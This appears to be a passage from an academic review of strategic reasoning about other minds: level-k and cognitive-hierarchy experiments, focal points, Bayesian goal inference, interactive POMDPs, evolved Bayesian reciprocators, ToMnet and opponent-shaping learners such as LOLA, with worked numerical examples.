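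A step or two of reasoning can be enough for a group to coordinate. In a market-entry game, entering pays 1 if the market has room for everyone who enters and 0 if it doesn't, while staying out pays 0.5. In experiments, the number of entrants follows the size of the market closely, even though the players can't communicate. Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". To see how this could happen, suppose there is room for 30% of the players. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players expect half the others to enter, so they stay out. Level-2 players expect only 20% to enter (half of the level-0 players), so they enter. Players at higher levels fill the gaps they expect lower levels to leave, as though they were moving later.

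The same model predicts that larger groups will coordinate less well when success requires everyone to take a risk. Suppose a risky action pays 1 if all the players choose it and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 0.4. In a pair, a level-1 player thinks the risky action has a ½ chance of success and takes it. In a group of three, she thinks the chance is ¼ and plays safe. Higher-level players make the same choices. Experiments have found that larger groups settle on the safe action more often.

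### The 11–20 game

The guessing game is an imperfect measure of how deeply players reason about others, because some may know the equilibrium or eliminate high numbers without thinking about levels. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game with fewer distractions. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

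The obvious request is 20, which makes it a natural level 0. The best response to 20 is 19, to 19 is 18, and to 18 is 17. A level-2 player doesn't have to be certain that the other player will choose 19. If the other player will choose either 19 or 20, 18 is the best request whenever the probability of 19 is above 52.5%.

Of 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. In the Nash equilibrium, players would ask for 15 or 16 half the time, but only 7% of the students did. When Arad and Rubinstein asked the students afterwards to explain their choices, nearly all who had chosen 17, 18 or 19 described this kind of step-by-step reasoning, and only one student described a fourth step.

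Arad and Rubinstein also tested whether the students had stopped at 17 because each further step meant giving up a guaranteed shekel. They gave 53 students a version in which every number below 20 guaranteed the same amount, and these students didn't go any further. The most common choice was 19, at 40%, and only 16% chose a number below 17.

Arad and Rubinstein suggest that people stop because they don't expect others to take more than two steps of reasoning, and that this may be related to a limit in language. Most people can't follow a sentence about what Ann thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks Bob thinks she will do. However, a player can count down 20, 19, 18, 17 and remember only the last number, without keeping such a sentence in mind.

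### Why a choice may not reveal its depth

In some games, players at different levels choose the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two players who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. Suppose there are ten identical items and a level-0 player claims six. Level 1 then claims the remaining four, and level 2 claims six again, so a player who claims six may be at level 0 or level 2. To test language models, Zhang and Sarkar designed games in which each level, up to a limit, has its own action.

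The starting point of a player's reasoning can also be unclear. If the target is half the average, a guess of 25 could be one step from 50 or two steps from 100. Nagel used other fractions partly to separate these explanations, and concluded that most players don't start from 100.

Even in a game with a separate action for each level of reasoning, a player can choose a level's action by guessing. In the 11–20 game, a request of 14 would count as level 6, but students who asked for such low numbers often said they were guessing. Players also make mistakes. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) treats cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a model in which people choose better-paying actions more often, but not always. Its experiments found evidence that people choose this way and, in some games, that they underestimate how well others respond to payoffs.

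A low level may also reflect a player's opinion of the others rather than her own limit, as with Ann when she stops after her third e-mail. Asking players what they expect can help separate the two, but it may change what they do. Camerer and colleagues report that people sometimes take more steps of reasoning when they have to state their beliefs about others. Other researchers have recorded which payoffs players look up on a screen, or studied the arguments players use to persuade a teammate.

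### Does a person have a fixed depth?

The estimates vary too much for depth of reasoning to be a fixed trait. In the guessing game, τ was 1.0 for company chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In a version whose equilibrium was 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per round roughly doubled τ. Depth also depends on the game. When Arad and Rubinstein changed the rules so that 20 won the bonus against 11, the share of students choosing 19 rose from 12% to 47%. The students apparently expected more people to choose 20, so they took fewer steps.

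Camerer and colleagues suggest that people may weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning against the effort it takes. If so, people would reason further when the stakes are higher or when training makes each step easier. This is plausible, but it makes τ, the average number of steps, harder to predict in a new game. A τ of 1.5 is a reasonable first guess for a group, but a poor measure of how deeply any one person can think.

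A more serious objection is that researchers can choose level 0 after seeing the data. In hide-and-seek experiments, one player hides something in one of several places and the other looks for it. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri fitted the results with a model whose level-0 player is drawn to conspicuous places, and their best fit included many players at levels 3 and 4. But Stefan Penczynski studied players' own arguments in the same game and found that they had no common starting point and that few reasoned more than two steps beyond where they started. The high levels in the fitted model may therefore have come from the assumed level 0.

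One reply is to fix level 0 in advance. Camerer and colleagues assume that it is random in every game, which leaves only τ to adjust. This assumption hardly matters in the 11–20 game, since level-1 players ask for 19 whether level-0 players always ask for 20 or pick at random. But a random level 0 can't explain how people coordinate when all the options pay the same. If Bob is equally likely to say "heads" or "tails", Ann has no reason to prefer either, and neither does a player at any higher level.

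### Focal points

People can often coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described asking people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. He also asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. His respondents were mainly from nearby Connecticut, and many would have arrived in New York at that station, so which choice stands out depends on a shared background.

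Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, turned such questions into a controlled experiment. Some participants simply gave any valid answer, while others tried to match a partner. Asked for a day of the year, people who were just picking gave widely scattered answers, but many of those trying to match chose Christmas Day. Three kinds of salience could help them:

- Primary salience is what comes to a person's mind without any reason to match. If the same answer comes to both minds, they match by accident.
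- Secondary salience is what a person expects to come to the other's mind, or expects the other to expect.
- Schelling salience belongs to an answer that a rule singles out, when both players would do well to follow that rule. It needn't be anyone's first thought.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with people and language models in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, and added a group who earned money for giving different answers. People matched 31% of the time when they were trying to match and 4% when they were trying to differ. The rate for people who were just picking an answer fell between the two. This shows that people adjust to what they expect of a partner. But Mehta and colleagues' design could not separate secondary salience from Schelling salience, as Ballestero and colleagues point out.

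Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tried to separate these explanations with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants saw lists of options with one of three instructions: pick any option, guess what another person had picked, or coordinate with another person. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), who later gave the questions to language models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, report that there were 14 questions in each city and around 50 participants.

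The "pick" answers measure level 0 directly, so researchers don't have to choose it afterwards. Suppose the options are beer, wine, whisky and water, and most people pick beer. In a cognitive hierarchy, level-1 players expect beer and choose it, and so do players at every higher level. The most common answer should therefore be the same under "guess" and "coordinate". A team reasoner instead looks for a rule that would work if both players followed it. The rule "choose the one without alcohol" leads both players to water, even though few people would pick or guess it.

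The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, while those from Nottingham supported cognitive hierarchy. Aharon and colleagues reanalysed the answers, using a language model to sort them, and found that people in Amsterdam favoured extreme options when picking or guessing. When coordinating, they chose a different kind of option and matched more often. People seem able to use either kind of reasoning, depending on the task, so an artificial agent that assumes only one will sometimes misjudge them.

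Researchers score these experiments with a coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). For example, if seven of ten people choose water and one chooses each of the other three drinks, the index is 42/90, or 0.47. Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised index of 1.87. Random choice would produce a normalised index of roughly 1.

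### Inferring goals from actions

In all these games, players have to predict each other before seeing anything. In daily life, people can often watch someone act and work out what they want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, propose that an observer imagines how a roughly rational person would pursue each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the actions:

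P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

Suppose Ann sees Bob leave home. The station is four blocks north and the school four blocks east, and she thinks he is equally likely to be going to either. At each corner he can go one block north or east. She assumes that he chooses a direction with probability proportional to exp(−β*d*), where *d* is the distance he would then have left, and β measures how reliably he takes the shorter way. Let β be 1. If he is going to the station, a step north leaves three blocks and a step east leaves five, so he goes north with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. If he is going to the school, he goes north with probability 0.12. After he walks one block north, Ann's probability that he is going to the station rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and after a second block north it rises to 0.98.

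The surroundings affect which plans are sensible. If roadworks blocked the street to the east, Bob would have to start north for either destination, and Ann could learn nothing about where he was going from his first step. She would miss this if she used a rule such as "people want whatever they are moving towards".

Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asked them to rate its possible goals at various points. In their first experiment, the best version of the model allowed the goal to change along the way, and its probabilities correlated with people's average ratings at over 0.9. This is strong evidence about what people conclude but weaker evidence about how they reach those conclusions, since a different mental process could give similar answers. The researchers also supplied the list of possible goals, whereas an observer in everyday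 life has to think of them herself.

With Julian Jara-Ettinger, they extended the model in 2017 to infer beliefs and desires together, in *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*. In one of their scenarios, a student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he most wanted a third truck, the Mexican one, and thought it might be behind the building. Neither conclusion makes sense without the other, so the model calculates

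P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire),

and updates the student's belief as each parking place comes into view. It matched people's judgements of desires very closely and their judgements of beliefs somewhat less well. It also did better than a version that assumed the student already knew where every truck was.

Kleiman-Weiner applied the same idea to people playing each other. Pairs of strangers moved around a grid to score points, and the grid changed after every round, so they couldn't just repeat a move that had worked. Players could often infer from a single ambiguous movement whether the other meant to cooperate or compete, and respond in kind. His model treats cooperation as doing one's part in a joint plan, much as in team reasoning, and competition as a best response to the other player. It uses Bayes' rule to infer whether the other player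 is cooperating or competing. After a few rounds, many pairs had developed roles and norms that made their cooperation more efficient.

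## Simulations of agents that plan with nested models of others

An agent that acts over many steps must infer what others want and also plan for how its moves will change the world, what it will then be able to observe, and how others will respond. Researchers have built simulated agents that do this using explicit beliefs about each other's beliefs. Because the researchers can set how many levels deep those beliefs go, they can measure how much each extra level helps.

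### Planning with incomplete information

The standard framework for one agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and observations, and the reward for each action in each state. It also gives the probability *T* that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability *O* of each observation in each state. The agent never sees the state itself, so it keeps a belief *b* over the possible states. After it takes action *a* and observes *o*, its new belief is

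*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*).

In the tiger game, a common test problem, Ann faces two closed doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger, which loses her 100 points. She can open a door, or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. If she starts with no idea where the tiger is and hears a growl on the left, her probability that it is on the left rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then have an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so she should listen again. After a second growl on the left, her probability rises to 0.97, and the expected value of opening the right-hand door rises to 6.7 points.

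### Putting the other agent into the state

Now Bob faces the same two doors. Whenever either player opens one, the tiger moves to a random door for the next turn. Bob's actions don't affect Ann's payoff directly, but once he opens a door, the growls she has already heard no longer help her locate the tiger. She also hears creaks that indicate with 90% accuracy whether Bob opened the left door, the right door or neither.

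An ordinary POMDP can include Bob only as noise, for example by assuming that on every turn he opens each door with probability 0.1. Ann can never improve this forecast, however long she plays. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, solved this problem with the interactive POMDP. Each of its states combines a state of the physical world with a model of the other agent:

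*IS* = *S* × *M*.

Here *S* is the set of physical states and *M* is the set of models of Bob that Ann considers possible. Transitions, observations and rewards now depend on both players' actions. Ann cannot observe Bob's model or change it directly, so she can influence his beliefs only through what he observes.

The models come in two kinds. A subintentional model predicts Bob's actions without attributing beliefs or goals to him. Examples are fictitious play and the assumption that all his actions are equally likely. An intentional model is one of Harsanyi's types. It contains Bob's beliefs, his payoffs, and what he can do and perceive, and in it he chooses the best action given all these. His beliefs may in turn cover models of Ann.

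Ann's belief update therefore has to include Bob's. If *m* is a model of Bob and *m*′ is the same model one turn later, then

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × P(*a*ᴮ | *m*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴬ, *a*ᴮ) × *O*ᴬ(*o*ᴬ | *s*′, *a*ᴬ, *a*ᴮ) × *O*ᴮ(*o*ᴮ | *s*′, *a*ᴬ, *a*ᴮ).

The superscripts stand for Ann and Bob. The sum runs over all earlier states and models, and over all of Bob's actions and observations that would turn *m* into *m*′. Ann works out what Bob would do under each model and how the world would change as a result. She weighs each possibility by how well it fits what she heard, then considers what Bob may have heard and updates the belief she attributes to him.

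Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress by building the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. These levels start higher than those in the guessing game, because a level-0 agent here already plans its best action. Ann then chooses a best response to what she expects of Bob, whether or not the two are in equilibrium.

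### One update in the tiger game

Suppose Ann is at level 1 and knows that Bob starts with no idea where the tiger is. Opening a door would then give him an average reward of -45, so she is sure he will listen. There are four possibilities for where the tiger is and what Bob hears. Ann then hears a growl on the left and no creak.

| Tiger | Bob hears a growl on the | Bob's new probability for "left" | Ann's probability before she hears anything | Ann's probability afterwards |
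|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | right | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | left | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

To get the last column, she multiplies the first two rows by 0.85 and the last two by 0.15, then rescales them so that they add up to 1. The silence makes no difference, because she already knew that Bob would listen. She now thinks the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and that Bob leans left with probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745.

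If she listens again and hears the same thing, her probability for "left" rises to 0.97. She gives probability 0.70 to Bob having heard two growls on the left, and 0.26 to his having heard one on each side, which would leave him with his initial belief. She gives the remaining 0.04 to his having heard two on the right, which would make him nearly sure of "right".

This second-order belief helps Ann only if she has enough moves left to use it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that with one move left, the level-1 agent did no better than an agent that treats Bob as noise. With two moves left, it did better because it could foresee that Bob would play differently on his last move. With three, it also gained from tracking his beliefs. In one three-move example, Ann starts with no information about what Bob believes. After one growl and no creak, she predicts that he will listen with probability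 0.966, whereas under the noise model the probability is still 0.8. She can therefore rely more on the growls she has heard. If she hears a creak, she knows that the tiger has probably moved and starts counting growls again.

### The cost of depth

If an agent at level *l* considers up to *M* models at each level, it has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ planning problems. With ten models per level, that is about 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Each problem is also hard on its own, and if the game has no fixed end, no algorithm can solve every case.

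In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009), the agent replaces its full belief with a random sample of possibilities, called particles. Each particle contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose own belief is another set of particles. The agent moves every particle forward one step, weights it by how well it fits the latest observation, and draws a new sample in which higher-weight particles appear more often. This concentrates computation on likely possibilities, but the computation needed still grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. If each belief has 100 particles, two levels of nesting require 10,000 particles at the lower level.

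Planning takes less computation if the agent uses a simpler model of the other agent. In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions for Interacting with Self-Interested Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2013), Ann still sees only part of the world but assumes that Bob sees all of it and thinks she does too. She then doesn't need to track his beliefs about the world, and can work out his strategy in advance from a "nested MDP", a cognitive hierarchy for games in which nothing is hidden. The computation grows only in proportion to the depth of nesting. In a test game with ten states, a leading approximation of the interactive POMDP took 177 seconds to plan two moves ahead and ran out of memory at three. Hoang and Low's method planned ten moves ahead in 24 seconds.

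A neural network can also learn which hypotheses to check. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, simulated a builder who wants to put together two particular blocks out of ten, and a second agent who wants either to help or to hinder. Neither knows the other's goal. An observer has to infer what the second agent wants, which requires working out what that agent thinks the builder wants. There are 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible motives, so exact inference checks 90 hypotheses. When a network proposed which ones to check, six were enough for similar accuracy. The network's guesses about the builder's goal were right only about 17% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from checking each proposal against a plan.

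In a second test, which involved predicting drivers' actions at a crossroads, the method did about as well with nine hypotheses as with 72. In one case, it correctly predicted that a driver would honk, because it inferred that she thought another driver hadn't seen her. A network trained to predict actions directly, without nested models, never predicted a honk correctly. It also became less accurate as the cars got closer and had to coordinate. Jha and colleagues tested their method only up to level 2.

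Such models have also become easier to write. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes memo, a programming language with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", which programmers can nest. The resulting models run on graphics processors.

### Agents that help those who would help them

Another way to avoid the regress is to rely on what both agents have seen. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, use this idea in the simulations behind Kleiman-Weiner's criticism of tit-for-tat. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values another player's payoff in proportion to the probability that the other player is a Reciprocator too. If *R*ᵢ is its own payoff, *R*ⱼ is player *j*'s payoff and *B*ᵢⱼ is that probability, it maximises

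*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ × *R*ⱼ.

Suppose Ann can give up 1 to give Bob 3. If she is a Reciprocator, giving is worth 3*B* − 1 to her, so she gives if *B* is above one third. Reciprocators start with *B* at 0.5, so they begin by giving. Suppose the other half of the probability is split equally between selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's equally. Suppose also that players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time.

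If Bob moves first and keeps his money, a selfish player would have done this on purpose, but a Reciprocator or an altruist only by mistake. The probability that he is a Reciprocator falls to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.09,

and Ann gives him nothing. This is how reciprocity follows from the utility function, without any rule about returning favours.

Now suppose Ann moved first and kept her money by accident. Bob's probability that she is a Reciprocator falls to 0.09, so a Reciprocator in his place would keep his money too. When he does, Ann can see that he may just be responding to her. Her probability that he is a Reciprocator rises to 0.66, and she gives on her next turn. That brings his probability that she is a Reciprocator back to 0.5, so he gives as well. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would have gone on punishing each other after the first accident.

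To forgive Bob, Ann needs to know what he believes about her. She works out what an outsider would conclude from the moves that both she and Bob have seen, and assumes that he has reached the same conclusion, instead of building nested models. In larger groups, a Reciprocator keeps one such set of beliefs for each group of players who have seen the same events. This takes little computation if all moves are public or all are private. If different moves have different audiences, the number of groups can double with every extra player.

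Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested these agents in a "Game Generator", which creates a new decision for every encounter. One player can do nothing or choose among options that each reduce its own payoff by a random amount and give others a larger benefit. The options have no labels, so a strategy such as "copy the last move" has no meaning. In each simulated population of ten, players occasionally switched to a random type or copied the type of another player, usually a successful one.

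When pairs met only once or twice, selfish players did best. When they met three or more times, Reciprocators became the most common type. In nine-encounter games, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions went wrong. They also spread when no pair met twice, if enough encounters were public. Public encounters helped them tell altruists from other Reciprocators, because altruists keep helping players everyone knows are selfish. Reciprocators withhold help from selfish players and from anyone who helps selfish players. This behavior resembles a norm, although the agents have no beliefs about what anyone ought to do.

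Observation errors did more harm than action errors. When every encounter was public, cooperation survived even with over 20% of actions going wrong, but selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. Observation errors leave players with different evidence while each still assumes everyone saw the same thing, so the shortcut that replaces nested beliefs gives wrong answers.

The team then added Reciprocators, which use theory of mind, to simulated populations of 100 playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against seven standard strategies, including tit-for-tat. Without Reciprocators, cooperation survived only in long games with few errors. The most successful strategy was then "win-stay, lose-shift", which changes its move after a bad result, or, when players took turns, "Forgiver", which punishes a defection once. Neither uses a model of the other player. Adding Reciprocators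 extended cooperation to shorter games, smaller benefits and error rates two to three times as high as the standard strategies could tolerate.

Two features of the design favoured the Reciprocators. Their prior gave some probability to every type of player in the simulation, so it always contained a grain of truth. The simulation also did not penalise them for their extra reasoning.

### When does theory of mind evolve?

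Under other conditions, evolution may favour simpler players. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), players' actions change their environment. Any defection moves a pair from a rich state, where cooperation produces large benefits, to a poor one. The Bayesian player estimates how likely the other is to cooperate after each move in each state, then adopts the most probable estimate as its own strategy. It models its opponent without theory of mind, since it estimates the opponent's habits but not their beliefs or goals.

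The Bayesian player resisted a wide range of fixed strategies, especially those selfish in the rich state. In an evolving population it raised cooperation and dominated the others, but only when ordinary tit-for-tat was absent. Its success also depended on how easily a pair could return to the rich state. So learning about a partner isn't always an evolutionary advantage over copying the partner's last move.

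Optimism may also matter. Lenaerts, Saponara, Pacheco and Santos report in *ToM4AI 2026* (a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues) that theory of mind and optimistic beliefs emerge together in a sequential dilemma with growing rewards. For example, if players take turns deciding whether to stop, and the total reward grows each time they continue, two players who expect each other to stop early will end up with little, while two who wrongly expect each other to continue may both do better.

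### Opponents that fit no model

An agent with a detailed but wrong model can do worse than one with no model at all. Hoang and Low tested a level-1 interactive-POMDP player in a zero-sum game. It won 13.3 points on average against an opponent that saw as little as the player assumed, but lost 37.9 against one that saw the exact state of the game. The player planned only two moves ahead in both cases, so that can't explain the difference. Hoang and Low's own player assumed an opponent who sees everything, and it beat both, winning 17.4 and 24.7 points. At least in this game, overestimating an opponent seems safer than underestimating one. Hoang and Low also proved that the loss from a wrong prediction grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the predicted probabilities.

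An agent's models never include an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. A level-1 agent considers only level-0 models, so it can't represent a level-2 opponent, which is modelling it. This leaves it open to deception. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and only Ann knows which. She steps towards one door, then Bob picks a door, and if he picks the wrong one, Ann gets the prize. Bob, at level 1, thinks Ann steps towards the prize with probability either 0.9 or 0.7, so he picks the door she steps towards. Ann, at level 2, foresees this, steps towards the empty door and wins every time.

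Bob still follows Ann after ten rounds in which she stepped the wrong way, even if he sees where the prize was after each round. By Bayes' rule, those rounds favour his 0.7 model over his 0.9 model by 59,049 to 1. But the rule compares his models only with each other, and both are wrong. Even under the 0.7 model, the chance of ten wrong steps in a row is about 1 in 170,000.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives shallow agents a defence that uses this kind of mismatch. The agent compares its observations with its models' predictions. If the gap is too large, it concludes that it faces an opponent it cannot model, even though it doesn't understand how the deception works. It then stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy. Bob, for example, could toss a coin to pick a door, which would win him half the rounds whatever Ann did.

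The defence can also deter deception. In one test game, a repeated ultimatum game, a sender proposes how to split some money, and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. A receiver that refuses an offer from a sender it suspects of deception gives up money in that round, but the sender loses too. In this game and in a zero-sum game with hidden payoffs, the defence led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by deeper reasoners. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that an even more sophisticated opponent could model the detector as well. But to avoid setting it off, that opponent would have to behave roughly as its victim expects, which limits what it can gain. If the detector is too sensitive, an agent would also see deception where there is none.

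### Where extra depth stops paying

Reasoning more deeply than the other player can be useless or even harmful. Hoang and Low ran 800 simulations of a driverless car meeting a human-driven car at a crossroads. They programmed the human-driven car to avoid collisions while assuming that the other car moved at random. Driverless cars at levels 1 and 2 both did better than one at level 0 on a combined measure of delays and accidents. A level-1 model already describes a driver who assumes the other car moves at random, so a second level should add little.

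Reasoning too deeply about others can also lead an agent to see strategy in innocent behaviour. *Between prudence and paranoia*, by Alon, Schulz and colleagues, reports simulations in which deep reasoning, when its depth suited the situation, produced successful deception and reasonable scepticism. Agents whose theory of mind was too sophisticated became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

An agent therefore needs to estimate how deeply the other one reasons, as Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) point out in *Game Theory of Mind*. Zhu and colleagues propose a simple way to do this with a cognitive hierarchy. The agent starts with an estimate *a*/*b* of the average level, where a larger *b* means more confidence. After *m* rounds in which the other player used strategies of levels *k*₁ to *k*ₘ, the new estimate is

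(*a* + *k*₁ + … + *k*ₘ) / (*b* + *m*).

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the agent first expects an average level of 1.5. After seeing levels 2, 2 and 3, it expects an average of (3 + 7)/(2 + 3) = 2. Zhu and colleagues have not yet tested the method in experiments. The method also requires the agent to recognise which level produced each strategy, which is difficult when several levels choose the same action and impossible when the other player's behaviour doesn't come from any level in the hierarchy.

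## Simulations of agents that learn to predict and influence others

An agent can also learn to predict others from experience, without a programmer supplying models of them. This is harder when the others are learning too. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods avoided this problem by assuming that the others' behaviour was fixed.

### Why independent learners tend to defect

Suppose Ann and Bob are reinforcement learners playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their policies start out nearly random, so Bob cooperates about half the time whatever Ann did in the previous round. Defecting therefore earns Ann an average of 1.5 more per round than cooperating, and she learns to defect. Bob learns to defect for the same reason. Either of them could now do well with a partner who rewarded cooperation, but each is playing against a partner who has learned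 to defect.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 simulations of such pairs. Each player received −1 per round when both cooperated and −2 when both defected. When each learner treated the other's strategy as fixed, the average payoff was −1.98, which means the agents defected almost all the time.

### A network that learns to predict other agents

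One response is to train a predictor on many different agents, so that it needs little evidence about a new one. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network of this kind called ToMnet, which has three parts:

- The character net reads records of what an agent did in earlier episodes and compresses them into a short list of numbers.
- The mental-state net does the same for the current episode so far.
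- The prediction net takes both lists and the current state of the world. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next move, the object it will take and the places it will visit.

ToMnet's weights store what the training agents have in common and act as a prior, while the lists of numbers describe the individual agent. In the simplest test, each agent moved at random with its own fixed probabilities, and ToMnet's predictions came close to those given by Bayes' rule.

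Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that had learned by reinforcement to find a preferred object in a small maze. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some could both see and remember. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and predicted the behaviour of 120 others, inferring each agent's kind from its past episodes. It also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following the wall on its right and one that followed the wall on its left.

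The false-belief test adapts a well-known test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where Sally will look. In the maze, an agent sees its preferred object but must visit another square before going back for it. When it reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. Agents that saw the swap were much less likely to turn back towards the old location, while those that couldn't see it headed back as before. ToMnet, which could see the whole maze, predicted both patterns. It did so even when trained without swaps, though it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents.

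ToMnet therefore learned to distinguish what it could observe from what the agents would respond to. It is less clear whether ToMnet represents beliefs, since it could pass the test by learning that changes more than two squares away don't affect an agent's next move. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version that outputs agents' beliefs, but it needed the agents' own belief reports as training data.

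Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, criticise ToMnet's internal representations as opaque. Their network uses a simulated pedestrian's path so far, along with explicit estimates of what the pedestrian wants and which places they think are open, to predict where they are going. Researchers can edit either estimate and see how the prediction changes. When the pedestrian's estimated beliefs were edited to mark a place as closed, the network gave that place a lower probability of being the destination, though the effect was complex. Training the network requires knowing the pedestrians' true beliefs, which is possible only in a simulation.

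### Learning to influence how the other learns

ToMnet only observes other agents. Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA, a learner that plays the game itself and accounts for how its own policy will change what the other player learns.

Suppose that one number *a* describes Ann's policy and one number *b* describes Bob's, and that their expected payoffs are *V*ᴬ(*a*, *b*) and *V*ᴮ(*a*, *b*). An ordinary learner changes *a* in whichever direction raises *V*ᴬ, treating *b* as fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that Bob is about to take an ordinary learning step of his own,

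Δ*b* = η × ∂*V*ᴮ/∂*b*,

and tries to raise *V*ᴬ(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*), her payoff after that step. Her own step is then approximately

Δ*a* = δ × [∂*V*ᴬ/∂*a* + η × ∂*V*ᴬ/∂*b* × ∂²*V*ᴮ/∂*a*∂*b*],

where δ and η are the sizes of the two players' steps. The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much Bob's policy matters to Ann by how much her policy changes the direction in which he learns.

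For example, suppose Bob can give up 1 to give Ann 3, and if he does, she can do the same for him. He gives with probability *b*, and she returns the gift with probability *a*. Then *V*ᴬ = 3*b* − *ab* and *V*ᴮ = 3*ab* − *b*. Let *a* be 0.2, *b* be 0.5 and η be 0.1. The first term is −0.5 because Ann gives up 1 each time she returns a gift, so an ordinary learner would return fewer. But LOLA's second term is 0.1 × 2.8 × 3 = 0.84, so the total is positive and Ann learns to return more. Bob's gradient is 3*a* − 1 = −0.4, so at first he learns to give less, but once *a* passes one third, he starts learning to give more.

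In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners averaged a payoff of −1.06 per round, close to that of full cooperation. Their policies were consistent with tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. In the coin-collecting game that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner later used, about 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour, while ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. These LOLA learners had direct access to the other's policy. When they had to estimate it from the other's moves, the share of coins in their own colour fell to about 60%.

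### When both agents use LOLA

When both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other will take an ordinary learning step. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) calls such agents "arrogant", because each acts as if the other will adapt to it. In one simple game, they push in opposite directions and both end up worse off.

Ann could instead assume that Bob uses LOLA, or that he assumes she does, and so on, much as in a level-k model. In Foerster and colleagues' simulations, one extra level gave no advantage against a LOLA player, and both did slightly worse than two LOLA players. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, show that the series of ever-higher levels may never settle down. They define two learning rules as consistent if each player's step is the right one given the step the other will actually take:

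- Δ*a* = α × ∂/∂*a* [*V*ᴬ(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*)]
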